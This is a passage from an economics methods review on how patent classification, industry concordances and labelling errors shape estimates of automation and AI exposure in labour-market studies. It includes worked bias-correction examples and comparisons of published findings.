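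Hémous and colleagues tried the Lybbert and Zolas table as a check on their own. The number of industries fell from 133 to 71, and the standard deviation of the automation share rose from 1.3 to 8.6 percentage points, though the share still predicted a decline in routine work. Direct links from patent codes to industries separate industries that the investment table blends. Some of the extra spread may also be noise, but nobody has measured how much.

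### Other tables, and how long they last

The Yale Technology Concordance, from the early 1990s, uses Canadian patents granted between 1978 and 1993. Examiners assigned each patent an industry of manufacture and a sector of use. Because experts judged each patent individually, the Yale table has a better basis for distinguishing the two than the other tables do. But its data end in 1993 and it uses the Canadian industry system, so studies of other countries have to convert its results through further tables.

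Each conversion between classification systems adds error, particularly when one code splits into several. Hémous and colleagues use at least six conversion tables in sequence, including two just to get from standard industry codes to the census categories in their task data. Lybbert and Zolas need fewer because they link patent codes directly to several industry classifications.

The most convenient option is the industry code that PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's worldwide database, has included since 2015 for each application with an IPC code. These codes come from a Eurostat table based on the main industry of the firms that own the patents. A researcher who uses them to study workers will therefore measure the sector of invention, perhaps without noticing.

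Goldschlag, Lybbert and Zolas (2019), in *Tracking the Technological Composition of Industries with Algorithmic Patent Concordances*, compared their text-based links with the Eurostat table and found similar patent counts by industry, which they present as a sign of accuracy. But this agreement is a little hard to square with the view that the text-based links capture where a technology is used, because the Eurostat table captures where it is invented. The broad industry groups in the comparison may hide the difference, or the text-based links may point to the industries that make a technology more often than researchers assume.

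They also compared their links with a table the USPTO had compiled by hand. The text method assigned more patents to food and beverages than the table did, and fewer to pharmaceuticals and synthetic materials. Food makers sell many different products, so their descriptions yield many search terms and matches. Counting automation patents this way would therefore exaggerate the exposure of food industries. The share of an industry's patents that involve automation is more reliable, as long as the extra matches contain the usual mix of automation and other machinery.

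A fixed table becomes less accurate as industries change. Goldschlag and colleagues measured how fast by rebuilding their links between technologies and industries from patents in five-year windows. One year's weights explain 92 percent of the variation in the next year's, but much of that agreement arises because neighbouring windows share four of their five years. For windows thirty years apart, which don't overlap, the figure is 49 percent. The technology most closely linked to an industry in 1980 had a 39 percent chance of still ranking first in 2010.

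Goldschlag and colleagues call this persistence strong, but the same figures seem like a reason to rebuild the table every decade or so in a study that covers thirty years. For instance, the main technology of magnetic and optical media makers changed from information storage (class G11) to computing (G06), while apparel accessories hardly changed.

### From patents to occupations

Industry shares give everyone in a warehouse the same measured exposure, although robots affect pickers more than accountants. Several researchers therefore compare patents with job descriptions instead of assigning them to industries.

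Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, finds patents by keyword and uses software to extract verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from their titles. He looks for the same pairs in O*NET, a United States Department of Labor database of the tasks in each occupation. A task is more exposed the more its pairs overlap with those in the patents, and an occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, weighted by their importance. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he drew 8,000 pairs from 16,400 AI patents.

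If the warehouse robot's patent were titled "Method for picking items from shelves", the verb-noun pair "pick" and "item" would point to order pickers without any table of industries. The title "Mobile shelving robot" would yield no pair because it has no verb. A title with "retrieve" and "goods" could also fail to match order pickers, even though it means the same thing.

Webb finds low-wage jobs most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software, and high-wage jobs to AI. He applies the same steps to all three technologies, so differences in method can't explain the contrast, but differences between the keyword lists could.

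Newer methods try to capture meaning as well as words. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe two, one by Prytkova and co-authors and one by Septiandri and co-authors. Both use language models to turn patents and O*NET tasks into lists of numbers, then measure how similar the lists are. "Retrieve goods" and "pick items" would get similar lists. But readers can't see which words produced a match. Septiandri and co-authors propose their measure in *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023), partly to address the limits of Webb's word pairs.

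Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, also compare whole texts, but they select patents by importance, not technology. They keep "breakthrough" patents, the top 10 percent on a measure of how much a patent differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe the filter as based on citations, but Kogan and colleagues' conference slides define it by text similarity. Under either definition, nobody can identify a breakthrough until later patents exist, so the method is least useful for the newest technology.

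Such a comparison also picks up tools that help people do their jobs, such as a headset that directs an order picker around a warehouse. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (2023), a later paper by the same team, separates exposure to labour-saving and labour-augmenting technology. Labour-saving exposure lowers earnings for blue-collar and white-collar workers of all ages. Labour-augmenting exposure raises the total wages paid to a group, mainly because firms employ more people. New entrants earn more, while incumbents, especially older and better-paid white-collar workers, earn less. A single exposure score would have mixed these effects.

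Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller match patents to task descriptions to find automation, and to data on what each occupation produces to find augmentation. One patent can count as both. For example, a warehouse robot may replace pickers and also create work for the technicians who maintain it.

Researchers can convert occupation scores into an industry score by weighting each occupation by its share of the industry's employment. If pickers have a score of 0.5 and make up 40 percent of warehouse workers, drivers have a score of 0.2 and make up 10 percent, and the rest have a score of zero, the industry's exposure is 0.22. This method works as easily for services as for factories. A study of warehouses would benefit from using it alongside the share from equipment purchases, because each measure misses some differences. Occupation scores are based on the work people do, so a picker in a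 large automated depot gets the same score as one in a small shop's storeroom. The purchase measure is based on the equipment that firms buy, but it doesn't distinguish pickers from accountants.

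## How the choices change exposure estimates

Suppose AI makes up 10 percent of one industry's patents and 2 percent of another's. The researcher searches both sets of patents with the keyword list from the earlier base-rate example, which finds 90 percent of the AI patents and wrongly labels 3 percent of the rest as AI.

| | More exposed industry | Less exposed industry |
|---|---|---|
| True AI share | 10% | 2% |
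| Correct labels per 1,000 patents | 90 | 18 |
| Wrong labels per 1,000 patents | 27 | 29 |
| Measured AI share | 11.7% | 4.7% |

The true shares differ by a factor of five, but the measured shares differ by a factor of only 2.5 because mislabeled patents add nearly the same amount to both industries' shares.

With b for the true share, m for the measured share, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the measured share is

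m = f + (r − f) × b

and solving for b gives the correction:

b = (m − f) ÷ (r − f)

For the less exposed industry, this is (4.74 − 3) ÷ (90 − 3), or 2 percent. The same calculation recovers 10 percent for the more exposed industry.

The errors distort the gap between the industries less, shrinking it only from 8 points to about 7. The resulting bias in an estimated effect depends on the form of the regression. Suppose each extra point of AI share truly lowers employment growth by one point, so the two industries differ by 8 points in growth. A regression on the measured share would estimate a reduction of 1.15 points per point of share, because it divides the same 8 points by a gap of about 7. A regression on the logarithm of the share would overstate the effect far more, by 78 percent, giving 8.9 points per log unit instead of 5.0.

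Misclassification distorts counts differently. If the less exposed industry has 10,000 patents and the more exposed one has 1,000, their true AI counts are 200 and 100. The method would count 474 and 117, raising the ratio from 2 to about 4 because the larger industry has more non-AI patents to mislabel.

The correction also depends on how well the researcher knows f. If readers found 12 wrong labels among 400 non-AI patents, the 95 percent interval for f would run from 1.7 to 5.2 percent. The corrected share of the less exposed industry could then range from slightly below zero to 3.4 percent. The corrected gap would stay close to 8 points across that range.

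### When error rates differ between industries

The formula uses one recall and one false positive rate for every industry. The next table varies the false positive rate of the less exposed industry, keeping its true share at 2 percent and its recall at 90 percent. The researcher still corrects with a 3 percent false positive rate.

| Actual false positive rate | Measured share | "Corrected" share |
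|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.8% | −0.3% |
| 3% | 4.7% | 2.0% |
| 6% | 7.7% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 11.6% | 9.9% |

In the last row, the industry looks as exposed as one with five times its true share. A false-positive rate that high is possible where a keyword has another common meaning, as "transformer" does for makers of power equipment. Recall can also differ between industries. If the method found only 60 percent of the AI patents in the more exposed industry, the correction would put its share at 6.6 percent instead of 10.

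The classifier in the published version of *Benign Effects of Automation* (Mann and Püttmann 2023) shows the problem in real data. On 199 hand-classified test patents, it wrongly labelled 23 percent of the non-automation patents as automation and missed 22 percent of the automation patents. It labels 23 percent of all United States patents as automation in 1976 and 59 percent in 2014. Correcting these shares with the formula and the test error rates gives 0 percent and 65 percent. The zero is not credible, because inventors had been patenting numerically controlled machine tools for years by 1976. Either the classifier made fewer false positives on older patents, or 199 patents were too few to estimate its error rates reliably. In either case, applying the correction would badly distort the trend.

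A researcher can guard against this by estimating error rates separately for groups of similar industries and periods. If the budget allows only a few groups, the industries whose patents are most likely to use a keyword in another sense should come first.

### Routine work under different labels and concordances

Hémous and colleagues regress changes in an industry's work between 1980 and 1998 on its automation share. The table gives the coefficient on that share for three versions of the measure, with standard errors in brackets, to show how the choices affect the estimate. The third column keeps the auto95 label but replaces the equipment-purchase table with the Lybbert and Zolas concordance.

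| Outcome | auto95 | auto90 | auto95, Lybbert and Zolas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive tasks | −142 (37) | −72 (21) | −23 (5) |
| Routine manual tasks | −128 (39) | −61 (22) | −14 (6) |
| Ratio of college graduates to other workers | 3.8 (2.2) | 1.8 (1.2) | 0.7 (0.3) |
| Labour's share of income in manufacturing | −1.30 (0.65) | −0.74 (0.37) | −0.27 (0.11) |

The coefficient for routine cognitive tasks halves with the looser label and falls by five-sixths with the other concordance. Most of the second drop is a change of units. The automation share has a standard deviation of 0.013 in the main version and 0.086 with the Lybbert and Zolas table, so a one-point difference is large under one measure and trivial under the other. Multiplying each coefficient by its standard deviation gives the effect of a typical difference between industries:

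- main version: −142 × 0.013 = −1.9
- Lybbert and Zolas concordance: −23 × 0.086 = −2.0

Both are declines of about two centiles per decade, just under half a standard deviation of the outcome. The figures for routine manual tasks match less closely, at −1.7 and −1.2.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the Lybbert and Zolas regression covers only 71 industries, compared with 133 in the main one. Running the main regression on the same 71 industries would isolate the effect of the concordance.

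Hémous and colleagues do not report the standard deviation of the auto90 share. It would have to be 2.6 points, twice that of auto95, for the standardized effects to match. Auto90 covers 1.7 times as many patent families as auto95, and if its standard deviation were also 1.7 times as large, the standardized effect would be about −1.6. The effect therefore probably does weaken somewhat under auto90, as one would expect from adding less clear-cut patents.

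Under auto90, the result for college graduates loses statistical significance, though it was originally significant only at the 10 percent level. The labour share result goes from significant at the 5 percent level to significant at the 10 percent level, but this change means little because the coefficient is about twice its standard error in both cases. The two results for routine tasks remain significant at the 1 percent level. Counting only biadic patents has a similar effect to loosening the label. The routine cognitive coefficient becomes −121, and the result for college graduates again loses significance.

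The choice between sector of use and sector of invention also affects the estimates. When Hémous and colleagues include both shares in one regression, the coefficients for routine cognitive tasks are −143 for use and −22 for invention. The standardized coefficients are −1.9 and −1.3, so an industry's own automation patents predict a decline almost as well as the machines it buys. For routine manual tasks, only the sector of use has a significant effect. The control variables hardly matter by comparison, and without any of them the routine cognitive coefficient is −140.

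A coefficient per point therefore applies only to the measure used to estimate it. Hémous and colleagues simulate a permanent 10 percent fall in the high-skill wage premium and find that it would raise automation's share of machinery patents by 4.3 points. They combine this with the coefficient of −142 to get a decline in routine cognitive tasks of 6.1 centiles per decade, and warn against reading the result as a prediction. The same 4.3 points would give a decline of 3.1 centiles with the auto90 coefficient and only 1.0 with the Lybbert and Zolas coefficient. Even under auto95, the calculation extrapolates well beyond the usual variation between industries, because 4.3 points is more than three standard deviations of the industry shares.

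### Wage elasticities under auto95 and auto90

In the wage study, the patent label defines the outcome instead of the explanatory variable. Hémous and colleagues ask whether firms file more automation patents when their customers face higher wages. They follow 3,236 firms with auto95 patents from 1997 to 2011. For each firm, they average wages across 41 countries, giving more weight to countries where the firm had sought patents before 1995. The estimates are elasticities, so a value of 3 means a 1 percent rise in low-skill wages goes with 3 percent more patents two years later.

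| What the regression controls for | auto95 | auto90 | Machinery outside auto90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm and industry-year differences | 3.0 (0.8) | 2.3 (0.7) | 0.9 (0.7) |
| The same, plus shocks to the firm's home country | 2.2 (1.0) | 1.7 (0.8) | 0.3 (1.0) |
| The same, using only foreign wages | 4.2 (1.3) | 3.3 (1.1) | 1.1 (1.5) |

Across nine versions of the regression, the auto95 elasticity ranges from 2.2 to 5.3 (the published abstract of Hémous and colleagues gives 2 to 5). The auto90 elasticity ranges from 1.7 to 3.9, and in every version it is 10 to 34 percent lower than the auto95 elasticity.

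The lower elasticity for auto90 patents than for auto95 patents is consistent with the patents between the two cut-offs being a mix of automation and other machinery. About 59 percent of auto90 families are also auto95. If those have an elasticity of 3.0, the remaining 41 percent must have one of about 1.4 to give the auto90 average of 2.3. That is between the elasticities for clear automation patents (3.0) and other machinery (0.9), but closer to other machinery. The calculation is crude because the auto90 sample has 4,821 firms and the auto95 sample has 3,236.

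Low precision pulls the estimate in this kind of regression towards the elasticity of ordinary machinery. If 70 percent of the labelled patents are truly automation, with an elasticity of 3.0, and the rest respond like other machinery, with an elasticity of 0.9, the measured elasticity is about 2.4. Low recall does not bias the estimate by itself, because missing a constant fraction of the patents leaves percentage growth in the count unchanged. But both errors affect an exposure share.

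For machinery outside auto90, the response to low-skill wages is significant in only one of the nine versions, and there only at the 10 percent level. The response may still not be zero, because with only foreign wages the 95 percent interval runs from about −2 to 4, and its upper end is nearly as high as the auto95 estimate. A more direct test, a regression on the ratio of automation patents to other machinery patents, gives an elasticity of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8, so automation patents respond more strongly than other machinery patents by the same firms.

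How the comparison group is defined matters little. Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 lowered the cost of low-skill labour. Hémous and colleagues compare automation patents with other machinery patents across foreign firms that differ in how much they sell to Germany. The coefficient for the change in trend after 2005 is −1.10 when the comparison group is all machinery patents outside auto95 and −1.12 when it is all those outside auto90. For a firm with an average link to Germany, either figure means that automation patenting slowed by about 11 percent a year relative to other machinery patenting.

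### Opposite findings on employment

Mann and Püttmann find that automation creates jobs. One more unit of their automation measure raises the employed share of a local population by 0.36 percentage points over five years, about a quarter of the average increase. All of the gain is in services and other work outside manufacturing (0.35 points, standard error 0.11). The manufacturing estimate, −0.05, is not significant.

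Hémous and colleagues relate changes in log employment to the automation share and find employment losses in manufacturing, where the coefficient is −4.6 with a standard error of 1.5. The coefficient is more negative for manufacturing workers without a college degree (−6.1). Across all industries, it is −2.2 with a standard error of 3.5, which is not statistically significant.

| | Mann and Püttmann | Hémous and colleagues |
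|---|---|---|
| Period | 1977–2011, in seven five-year steps | 1980–1998, as one change |
| Unit | 708 commuting zones (local labour markets) | 133 industries, 58 of them in manufacturing |
| Patents covered | All fields, with most chemicals and drugs set to non-automation | Machinery |
| Label | Classifier trained on 560 patents | auto95 |
| Exposure | Logged counts, holding non-automation patents constant | Share of machinery patents |
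| Link to industries | Canadian examiners' judgements, 1990–1993 | Company records and equipment purchases |
| Design | Patents of foreigners, universities and governments stand in for those of US firms | Comparison of industries, holding computer use constant |

Two studies can find opposite effects on jobs, and both be right, just because they use different units of analysis. If new machines eliminate 50 factory jobs in a town, while cheaper production and higher incomes add 80 jobs in its shops and offices, a study of towns would find a gain of 30 jobs. A study of industries would find that factories with more automation shed workers, and it could not attribute the new shop jobs to the machines, because the shops bought none.

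The studies' different time periods do not explain why they disagree about manufacturing. Mann and Püttmann find that automation became less favourable over time, with significant losses in manufacturing from the 2000s. Hémous and colleagues find losses in data that end in 1998, a period in which Mann and Püttmann find none.

Classification could explain a good deal of the difference between the studies, mostly because they cover different fields. Mann and Püttmann label 2.2 million patents as automation, but only about 220,000 of these are among the machinery patents in the earlier comparison. The other nine-tenths are outside machinery, many of them in computing and communications. Employment may well grow alongside bank or office software but not alongside welding robots.

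The two studies agree more closely when the technology is similar. Mann and Püttmann find that automation reduces jobs in machinery, computer and transport equipment manufacturing, where firms use many robots. They also find that zones with many routine manufacturing jobs gain less from automation, while mining and business services gain most.

In Mann and Püttmann's regression, automation patents have a positive effect on employment, while patents that the classifier does not label as automation have a negative effect (−0.28). The label therefore determines which coefficient a patent counts towards. Mann and Püttmann suggest that chemical and drug firms file many of the non-automation patents to block competitors. The result for automation patents holds when they leave the non-automation patents out.

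Such results can change between versions of the same paper. In December 2017, Mann and Püttmann reported that the automation share of patents rose from 25 to 67 percent, and that this reduced manufacturing employment but increased service employment by more. In the published version, the share rises from 23 to 59 percent and the manufacturing decline is no longer significant. The revision may have changed the regressions as well as the labels, so the difference does not isolate the effect of the labels.

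### Changing the labels and keeping the regression

To tell whether the two studies disagree because of classification or design, a researcher would run each study's labels through the other's regression. Neither study reports an employment regression with the other's labels. The likely cause of the disagreement would be the unit of analysis if auto95 patents still raised total employment in the commuting-zone design, and the classification if they lowered it.

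Billington and Hanna (2021), in *That's classified! Inventing a new patent taxonomy*, used machine learning to build a new scheme for classifying patents by field of technology. They compared it with existing schemes on a long historical series of patents and found that the interpretation of regression coefficients depended on the scheme. They advise caution with much of the earlier research on innovation.

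Comparisons from 2025 and 2026, like that of Hötte and colleagues, have mostly looked at counts and rankings. Emer and colleagues (2026) studied how mistakes by models that assign CPC codes affect such statistics. The errors distorted estimates of activity in each technology and changed the rankings of countries and patent owners. They were worst in broad categories such as CPC section Y, whose labels cut across other fields, and a shortage of training examples did not fully explain this. AI also cuts across fields, so its patents could be misclassified in the same way. The wrong codes would then affect exposure measures, because the concordance starts from those codes.

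Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared AI exposure measures from many studies and found that they converge on high-wage jobs. This is good evidence for a broad claim about who is exposed. But the comparison mixes patent-based measures with ones based on expert judgement or language models, so it cannot show how changing the patent labels alone would affect exposure estimates.

### When errors shrink an estimate and when they do not

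Mann and Püttmann argue that if the classification is unbiased, mislabelled patents only add noise, which pushes estimates towards zero and makes an effect harder to detect. This common defence holds in some cases.

One such case is a regression on a yes-or-no label. Suppose a researcher compares firms that own an AI patent with firms that do not, and the labels are wrong at random. Some firms in the AI group do not belong there, and some AI firms are in the other group, so the two groups look more alike than they are. The estimated gap equals the true gap multiplied by

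precision − share of AI firms among those not labelled

If 67 percent of the firms labelled as AI firms and 2 percent of the unlabelled firms truly use AI, a true wage gap of 10 percent would appear as 6.5 percent.

Even an excellent classifier can shrink the estimated gap between AI firms and other firms by a lot. *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels* (2026), a paper on correcting such regressions, cites evidence that error rates below 1 percent can still cause substantial bias. If 2 percent of firms are AI firms and the classifier mislabels 0.9 percent of each group, only 69 percent of the firms it labels as AI firms are correctly labeled, and the estimated gap is too small by almost a third.

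Chance variation in an industry's patents also shrinks regression estimates. An industry with 200 machinery patents and an automation share of 7.5 percent has a standard error of 1.9 points, more than the 1.3-point spread between industries in the data of Hémous and colleagues. Much of the measured difference between industries with few patents would then be due to chance, and the regression would find only a weak link between automation share and any outcome. Hémous and colleagues weight industries by employment and report that their results hold when they exclude sectors with few machinery patents.

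Errors that are uniform across industries bias the coefficient in the opposite direction. As in the two-industry example, they narrow the differences between industry shares, which makes the coefficient per percentage point too large.

Classification errors that are correlated with the outcome can bias an estimate in either direction. Suppose that AI has no effect on employment and makes up 5 percent of patents in every industry. The method has a false positive rate of 2 percent in one group of industries and 6 percent in another, so it measures AI shares of 6.4 and 10.2 percent. If imports reduced employment by 10 percent more in the second group, AI would seem to reduce employment by 2.6 percent for each percentage point of measured share. If the false positives were concentrated in growing industries instead, AI would seem to create jobs. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025), a paper on software for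 misclassified data, notes that random errors in an exposure generally bias estimates towards zero, but errors that depend on other variables can reverse their sign.

Without a check by industry, it is hard to accept that Mann and Püttmann's labels have no underlying bias. After "automat", the word stems that count most in their classifier are "output", "execut", "inform", "input" and "detect". These are common in computing and electronics patents whether or not the invention automates anything, so false positives may cluster there. Their instrumental variables do not solve this, because they are built by applying the same classifier to the patents of foreigners, universities and governments and would repeat its systematic mistakes. The instruments would correct purely random noise, which should normally raise the estimate. The estimate instead fell from 0.44 to 0.36, which Mann and Püttmann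 attribute to firms' research responding to the labour market.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, measured this kind of selective error in job advertisements. A language model labelled 35,618 LinkedIn postings as remote or not. A regression on its labels put the pay advantage of remote work at 0.086 log points (about 9 percent), which rose to 0.14 (about 15 percent) after correction. The model labelled fewer than 1 percent of on-site jobs as remote, but it missed 55 percent of the remote ones. It identified remote jobs when a short advertisement mentioned remote work at the top but missed them when a long one mentioned it only once, and long advertisements tend to be for better-paid jobs.

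The remote jobs that the model missed paid about 8 log points more than comparable ones it identified. When Farahat kept the number of misses the same but chose them at random, about two-thirds of the bias disappeared. Removing the false positives did not change the bias, and an auditor who checked only precision would have approved the labels.

Labelling ten times as many postings would cut the standard error by two-thirds but leave the bias unchanged, so the confidence interval would narrow around the wrong value. When Farahat drew 200 new samples from the data, none of the usual 95 percent intervals contained the corrected value.

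The same problem can arise with patents, because a keyword search of abstracts misses inventions that mention AI only deep in the description. If these inventions come mostly from firms that pay better or grow faster, the misses are not random. Farahat's rule of thumb is that false positives cause most of the bias when errors are random and the technology is rare. Misses cause most of it once the missed cases differ from the found ones by about half the size of the effect.

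### Correcting the estimate with an audit

Some corrections, like the formula for the two industries, need only the error rates. Dias, Motta and Aono (2025), in *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates*, adjust regression coefficients using the true frequency of each category and the probability of each label given the true category, without observing the true category of any unit in the regression. In their simulations, correcting the intercept was crucial. The intercept can be wrong because false positives shift every industry's share upwards, as the 3 percent rate does in the two-industry example.

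Methods like this can fail if the errors are correlated with the outcome. *Adversarial Debiasing for Unbiased Parameter Recovery* (2025), which proposes its own method, compares the assumptions behind several corrections. One requires the user to name the cause of the errors in advance, such as cloud cover in satellite images. Prediction-powered inference instead uses a random sample of cases with known true labels, so the user doesn't need to know what causes the errors.

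In an exposure study, this means adjusting each industry's share by the errors that readers find in that industry:

corrected share = measured share − (wrong labels − missed patents) ÷ patents read

The less exposed industry has a measured share of 4.7 percent. Readers checking 400 of its patents would find about 12 wrongly labeled as AI and one AI patent that was missed, a net error of 11 patents, or 2.75 percentage points. Subtracting this from 4.7 gives about 2 percent, which matches the true share. The correction uses only this industry's own errors. However, its standard error is 0.9 points, and checking 400 patents in each of 133 industries would require reading 53,200 patents.

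Auditing patents by technology takes less work than auditing them by industry. Each industry's exposure share is an average over technology subclasses, so correcting the share of AI or automation patents in a few dozen groups of subclasses would correct the estimates for every industry. This assumes that errors within a group do not depend on which industry buys the machine, which seems reasonable for bakery ovens but not for general control systems.

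People who read the patents should not know the outcome. When a person read Farahat's job advertisements with the salary visible, the relationship between the resulting remote labels and pay was about three times as steep as when the salary was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive. For patents, this precaution takes almost no effort. The auditor can hide the owner's name and the industry, either of which might remind a reader which workers are losing jobs.
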